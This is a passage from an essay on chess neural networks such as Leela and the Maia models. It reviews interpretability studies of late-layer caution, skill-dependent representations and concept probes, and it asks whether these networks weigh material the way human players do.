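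Search also hides the problem in the full program's play. By definition, the policy head's top move solves none of the forgotten puzzles. Leela plays the right first move in 53.7% of them when it searches 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 97.8% with 800. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in its training games. If its network had the same bias against sacrifices, its games would show little sign of it.

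### A shift towards caution

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves at each layer would change various Stockfish terms. For a concept $c$, a position $s$ and a layer $\ell$, the concept preference is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to the move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. If a layer gives 40% to a move that improves king safety by 0.5 and 60% to a move that leaves it unchanged, its preference for king safety is 0.2.

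They averaged this over 10,000 positions from games between computers and focused on four terms: the safety of the player's king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats, and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

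To test whether this shift causes the forgetting or merely accompanies it, the researchers steered the network in the opposite direction. The best result came from making Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. They chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other, over 200 random splits, so the gain isn't just due to a lucky choice of setting. Steering in random directions did clearly worse under the same procedure.

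With one fixed strength, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in the general set but failed 129 that it had solved before. At the same strength, it recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose that strength.

This is good evidence that the late layers' caution contributes to the forgetting. However, with steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than restore dropped solutions. It seems to make Leela play more boldly in general. This helps in puzzles, where a winning move always exists, but it could easily lose games in ordinary positions.

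### Whether the caution is about material

The four terms that Sandmann and colleagues call safety-related do not establish that Leela overvalues material, because none of them is a material count, even though the paper includes preserving material in its meaning of safe play. King safety depends on factors such as the pawns around the king and the pieces attacking nearby squares. The threats term is closer to material because it covers undefended pieces and attacks on valuable ones, but it measures what a side might lose or win rather than the material it has.

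They also measured and steered along Stockfish's material term, but this term can't detect a reluctance to sacrifice. Concept preference covers only one move, and players don't lose pieces on their own move. If a queen takes a rook and is then captured, the measure records a gain of a rook. A quiet move changes the term only slightly, through adjustments for where the pieces stand. A preference for material in this sense is therefore mostly a preference for captures, and 77.9% of the winning first moves in the large forgotten set are captures. Steering Leela toward material could thus make it sacrifice more often.

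Sandmann and colleagues were concerned that steering might work only by promoting certain types of move, so they tested how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the alternatives in the same position. Material separated captures almost perfectly. Concepts more closely tied to move types steered somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related terms, all except the safety of the player's own king, did considerably better than this correlation predicts.

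Material was never the best direction for steering, either. When the researchers chose the concept, layer and strength together, the best choice was a safety-related term in all 200 splits. This doesn't support the idea that the material count causes the forgetting, but it doesn't rule out a role for material, since their measure of it mostly tracks captures.

A bias against losing material can't explain 43% of the forgotten solutions in the general set, because those solutions never take the player below the starting material balance. It might still explain why Leela drops sacrifices more often than other moves.

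We could test this by grouping the sacrifices in the existing puzzles according to how many points the player gives up. If Leela is biased against losing material itself, it should drop queen sacrifices most often, then rook sacrifices, then pawn sacrifices. We would have to match the puzzles by difficulty and by whether they end in checkmate, because giving up a queen usually requires a much more forceful follow-up than giving up a pawn.

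## Players and networks of different strength

Leela's network misses some winning sacrifices, but many club players would miss them too. Whether this counts against the claim that a network uses material "as people do" depends on which people we mean. The four marks of human use describe a fairly good player. A network that took every piece on offer would fail the third and fourth marks but might still be a good model of a beginner.

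### What research on players shows

Psychologists have studied how accurately players judge positions much more than how they weigh material. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) tested 63 players, from candidate masters (rated 2000 to 2200) to one player above 2800. They saw 56 positions from professional games for five seconds each and judged each one on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Error was the distance between a player's judgment and a chess program's evaluation. Skill accounted for 44% of the variance in error, so stronger players judge positions much better even with almost no time to calculate.

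Players also made larger errors in positions with more pieces (about 25 on average, compared with 16). This favours the theory that experts build their judgement of a position from familiar groups of pieces, which takes longer on a full board. If they instead grasped the position as a whole without identifying its parts, as a rival theory holds, the number of pieces shouldn't matter. But recognising a familiar group, such as a castled king behind its pawns, isn't the same as adding up the values of its pieces, so we still don't know whether masters count material.

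The same data could tell us more about material. For player $j$ and position $i$, we could fit

$$e_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j s_i + \gamma_j M_i$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the player's rating of the position, $s_i$ is the program's evaluation and $M_i$ is the material balance. A positive $\gamma_j$ would mean that the player overrates the side with more material, given how good its position really is. If $\gamma_j$ were smaller for stronger players, they would be better at looking past the count. However, even the weakest players in this sample are far from beginners. Chassy and colleagues describe two older experiments with weaker players, which also found that skill improves evaluations, but these gave players between 10 seconds and 3 minutes per position.

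*The geometry of expertise* (Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2014) compared 175,000 three-minute online games between players rated 1000 to 1400 with the same number between players rated above 1900. From the third move to the fortieth, the weaker players had fewer pieces left on average. Leone and colleagues suggest that weaker players reduce the number of pieces to make the game easier to follow. If so, they trade partly for reasons unrelated to who is ahead, which doesn't fit the fourth mark. But the figures don't separate trades from blunders, so the weaker players may just have blundered away more pieces.

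Skill may also depend more on how far players look ahead than on how they value the pieces. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) modelled how people play a version of four-in-a-row. In their model, a weighted count of features on the board gives a quick, rough estimate of the position, much as adding up piece values does in chess, and looking ahead then refines it. On this model, a beginner and a master could give a knight the same value and still disagree about a sacrifice, because only the master looks far enough ahead to see its consequences.

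Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, trained four evaluation functions on the games of weak players in four rating groups. They hoped each program would play as well as its group, but the programs differed far too little in strength. Either the players' evaluations don't differ much, or the training method failed to pick up the differences.

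None of these studies measures how much weight players at different levels give to material. To say that a network uses material as people do, we need data from people of a particular strength.

### Networks that imitate a rating

The Maia networks learn to predict the moves of people at a given rating, so we can measure how their predictions change when one side has an extra rook and compare this with what people of that rating did in similar positions. AlphaZero has no corresponding group of human players. Its value head relied on material before it relied on king safety, but an early checkpoint is a weak version of AlphaZero and was not meant to play like a beginner.

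Maia-2 is especially well suited to this comparison. According to Jiao and colleagues, its convolutional encoder processes the board without receiving the players' ratings. The ratings enter only afterwards, in two transformer blocks, where they change how attention combines the board features. If the encoder computes a material count for a position, that count must be the same at every rating, and only what the network does with it can change.

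Maia-2 and Maia-3 also predict the result of the game, which lets us test whether they have learned what a material imbalance is worth at each level. In the Lichess data on material imbalances, players above 2200 benefited far more than much weaker players from having two minor pieces against a rook. We could give a Maia network many quiet positions with this imbalance and change only the ratings. The predicted score of the side with the minor pieces should rise with the rating if the network has learned this difference, and stay the same if it relies on fixed point values.

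A Maia network models a group of players, as *Matilda* (2026) points out, and the group's average may not describe anyone in it. Suppose half the players at some rating make a certain trade 80% of the time when ahead and 40% when behind, and the other half make it 60% of the time regardless. A perfect model of the group would predict 70% when ahead and 50% when behind. It would look as if everyone at that rating gave some weight to material, when half gave it a lot and the others none. Models of individual players would help, such as the adapted version of Maia-2 in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, which needs only about 20 of a player's games.

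### Whether weak play means missing knowledge

Jiao and colleagues used Maia-2 to study why a network plays badly when its rating input is low. The network might fail to represent what matters in the position, or might represent it but not act on it. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at a higher rating, and keeps choosing that move as the rating increases further.

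They fitted linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, but not for material balance. Of these concepts, 128 describe whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. These 128 ignore piece values, so a queen attacked by one pawn and defended by another doesn't count as threatened, although trading a queen for a pawn loses a lot of material. The other 44 concepts cover forks, pins, open files, the safety of the king and queen, possible captures, and the bishop pair.

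The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the eleven rating bands. Probes fitted at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest. Some of this stability follows from the design, since the encoder gives the later layers the same board features at every rating. The paper also doesn't compare these results with probes fitted to the raw board, so part of the accuracy may come from information that the network merely passes along.

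The interventions are more informative. In one, the researchers retrained only the final layer, the policy head. In the other, they left that layer alone and amplified internal features associated with the concept that mattered in the position. They did this for the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions:

| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found, rating below 1200 | Best move found, rating 1800–1999 | Blunders |
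|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| Amplify random features | 16.3% | 89.4% | 47.3% |
| Amplify features for the concept | 42.7% | 90.7% | 32.1% |
| Retrain the final layer | 82.8% | 91.2% | 8.0% |

(The blunder rates cover only the ratings at which the unchanged network hadn't yet found the best move.)

Retraining the final layer also worked when the researchers used only activations from the highest rating. The new layer found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so the activations at low ratings contain most of what the network needs to play well in these positions.

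This is very good evidence that the best move is decodable at low ratings, but a retrained final layer is a kind of probe, which shows what a different output layer could do with the activations. Amplifying features is closer to a test of use because the network's own output layer still chooses the move. The gain from amplification is smaller, though well above the random control. Jiao and colleagues say that their results concern what can be recovered and don't identify the mechanism that normally makes Maia-2 play worse.

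I think the evidence favors unused knowledge over missing knowledge as the explanation for weak play on these concepts and positions. It can't support a general claim about weak play, because the researchers selected positions that Maia-2 solves at some rating. The question is still open for material. A natural next step is to fit a probe for the material balance, raise its reading by three points at each rating, and see whether the moves and predicted result change more at some ratings than at others.

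Even then, the answer may not apply to people. A beginner who leaves a rook undefended often has not noticed the threat. Maia-2 can represent a threat that the beginner missed and still predict the mistake, because its task is to predict the beginner's move.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, asked where in Maia-3 the rating has its effect. The version he studied has eight layers with 16 attention heads each, and each head moves information between squares in its own way. Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He summarised the results with a center of mass:

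$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} m_\ell}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in layer $\ell$. If only layers 2 and 6 matter, and they matter equally, the center is at layer 4. If layer 6 is three times as important as layer 2, the center is at layer 5.

For forks that attack the king and queen at once, the center moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The center also shifted for quiet moves and blunders. Because the network gives blunders a lower probability as the rating rises, the shift isn't just a sign of growing confidence in a move.

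Litman didn't probe for material or test a material count. The closest he came was a comparison of puzzle types, in which he subtracted the shift of the network's best other move in the same position:

| Winning move | Extra shift, in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | +0.51 |
| Taking an undefended piece | +0.24 |
| Checkmate in one | +0.15 |
| Checkmate in three | +0.12 |
| Sacrifice | +0.01 |

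The result for sacrifices is indistinguishable from zero. This does not show that Maia-3 weighs material in the same way at every rating, because the measure shows where the heads that affect a move are, not why the network favors the move. The category also mixes all kinds of sacrifices, whose effects could cancel out.

The results fit those for Maia-2, but they don't settle whether the network has knowledge it doesn't use at low ratings. One head in an early layer has roughly the same effect on forks at every rating. As the rating rises, two deeper heads become four to eight times as influential on knight forks, and they provide 30% of the total effect at 2500. At low ratings, these two heads may fail to compute the fork, or they may compute it while later layers make little use of it. Fitting probes to their outputs at each rating would help show which.

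Litman notes that people's planning depth also increases with expertise. The parallel is loose at best, because a deeper layer in the network isn't the same as looking a move further ahead. Checkmate in three caused no larger shift than checkmate in one.

### Concepts on a shuffled board

A network's agreement with human concepts might also be limited to the kinds of positions it knows well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tested this on the 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained. The test used Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The rules are otherwise nearly the same, but memorised openings are useless. According to the study, the transformer plays at a rating of about 2750 in ordinary chess and closer to amateur level in Chess960.

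The study covers six strategic concepts, none of which is material. The researchers fitted probes to ordinary positions from a standard test collection, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. These are the accuracies for the sparse probe:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
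| Knight outposts (advanced, well-supported squares) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three probing methods. Accuracy in detecting the concepts also fell in deeper layers, typically to 50–65%.

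The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. That is possible, but the problem could instead lie in the probe, which may have learned to recognise pawn structures that accompany a concept in ordinary games and are rarer in Chess960. The two sets of positions also come from different sources, so their labels may follow slightly different standards. Since the researchers didn't intervene on the activations, the results don't show which of these concepts the network uses in either game.

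Material would be a cleaner case because shuffling the starting pieces, as in Chess960, doesn't change how we count them. A sparse probe could still fail, for example if it estimated the number of rooks from a few squares near the corners, where rooks usually start. To rule this out, we could fit the probe to both standard and Chess960 positions, then shift the count in each. Pav estimated piece values for Chess960 as well, so we could compare the size of the effect with a human standard.

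Suppose the shift changed the expected result in ordinary positions but did nothing in Chess960. The network would then have a rule that agrees with human use of material in familiar positions, without the general rule that people can apply to any arrangement of the pieces. We could still use the probe to predict its behaviour in ordinary games, but we shouldn't say it has made the same connection as people. (Human intuition may also suffer on a shuffled board, particularly if experts rely on familiar groups of pieces. A fair comparison would give players the same positions.)

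### The same capture for different reasons

A network that predicts human moves well may work quite differently from a person. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) left all the weights of a Leela network unchanged and added a trainable branch that adjusts the activations at each layer according to a written description of the players. They trained the branch on human games. The combined system predicts human moves about as well as dedicated models do. Much of its chess knowledge comes from a network trained for strong play, so a system can match people's moves without first learning chess from people.

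Captures are especially easy to match without a material count. A network could learn a separate rule for each kind of piece, such as taking an undefended queen, or an undefended rook if no queen is available, and another rule for recapturing when the opponent has just taken something. These rules would rank captures in the same order as the point values without the network adding up the pieces on either side.

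Such habits can be specific and easy to mislabel. One attention head in the smallest version of Maia-3 at first seemed to detect knight forks. Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* used specially constructed positions to show that the head mostly lowers the scores of pointless knight moves. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman had already warned that the earlier tests used only a rating of 2700 and only forks that people had played. We could make the same mistake with a head that affects captures if we tested it only in positions where someone wins a piece.

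We need to change the material balance without changing the capture to distinguish a set of habits from an overall count. The earlier test with an even trade of knights and an extra rook does this. If the network only follows a habit about knights, the rook should hardly affect the probability of the trade.

With a Maia network, we can run this test at every rating and compare the results with how often people at each level make even trades when ahead and when behind. Strong players should trade more often when ahead. If beginners trade just as often either way, a network that follows habits would model them better than one that uses the material balance, which would be playing too well for a beginner.
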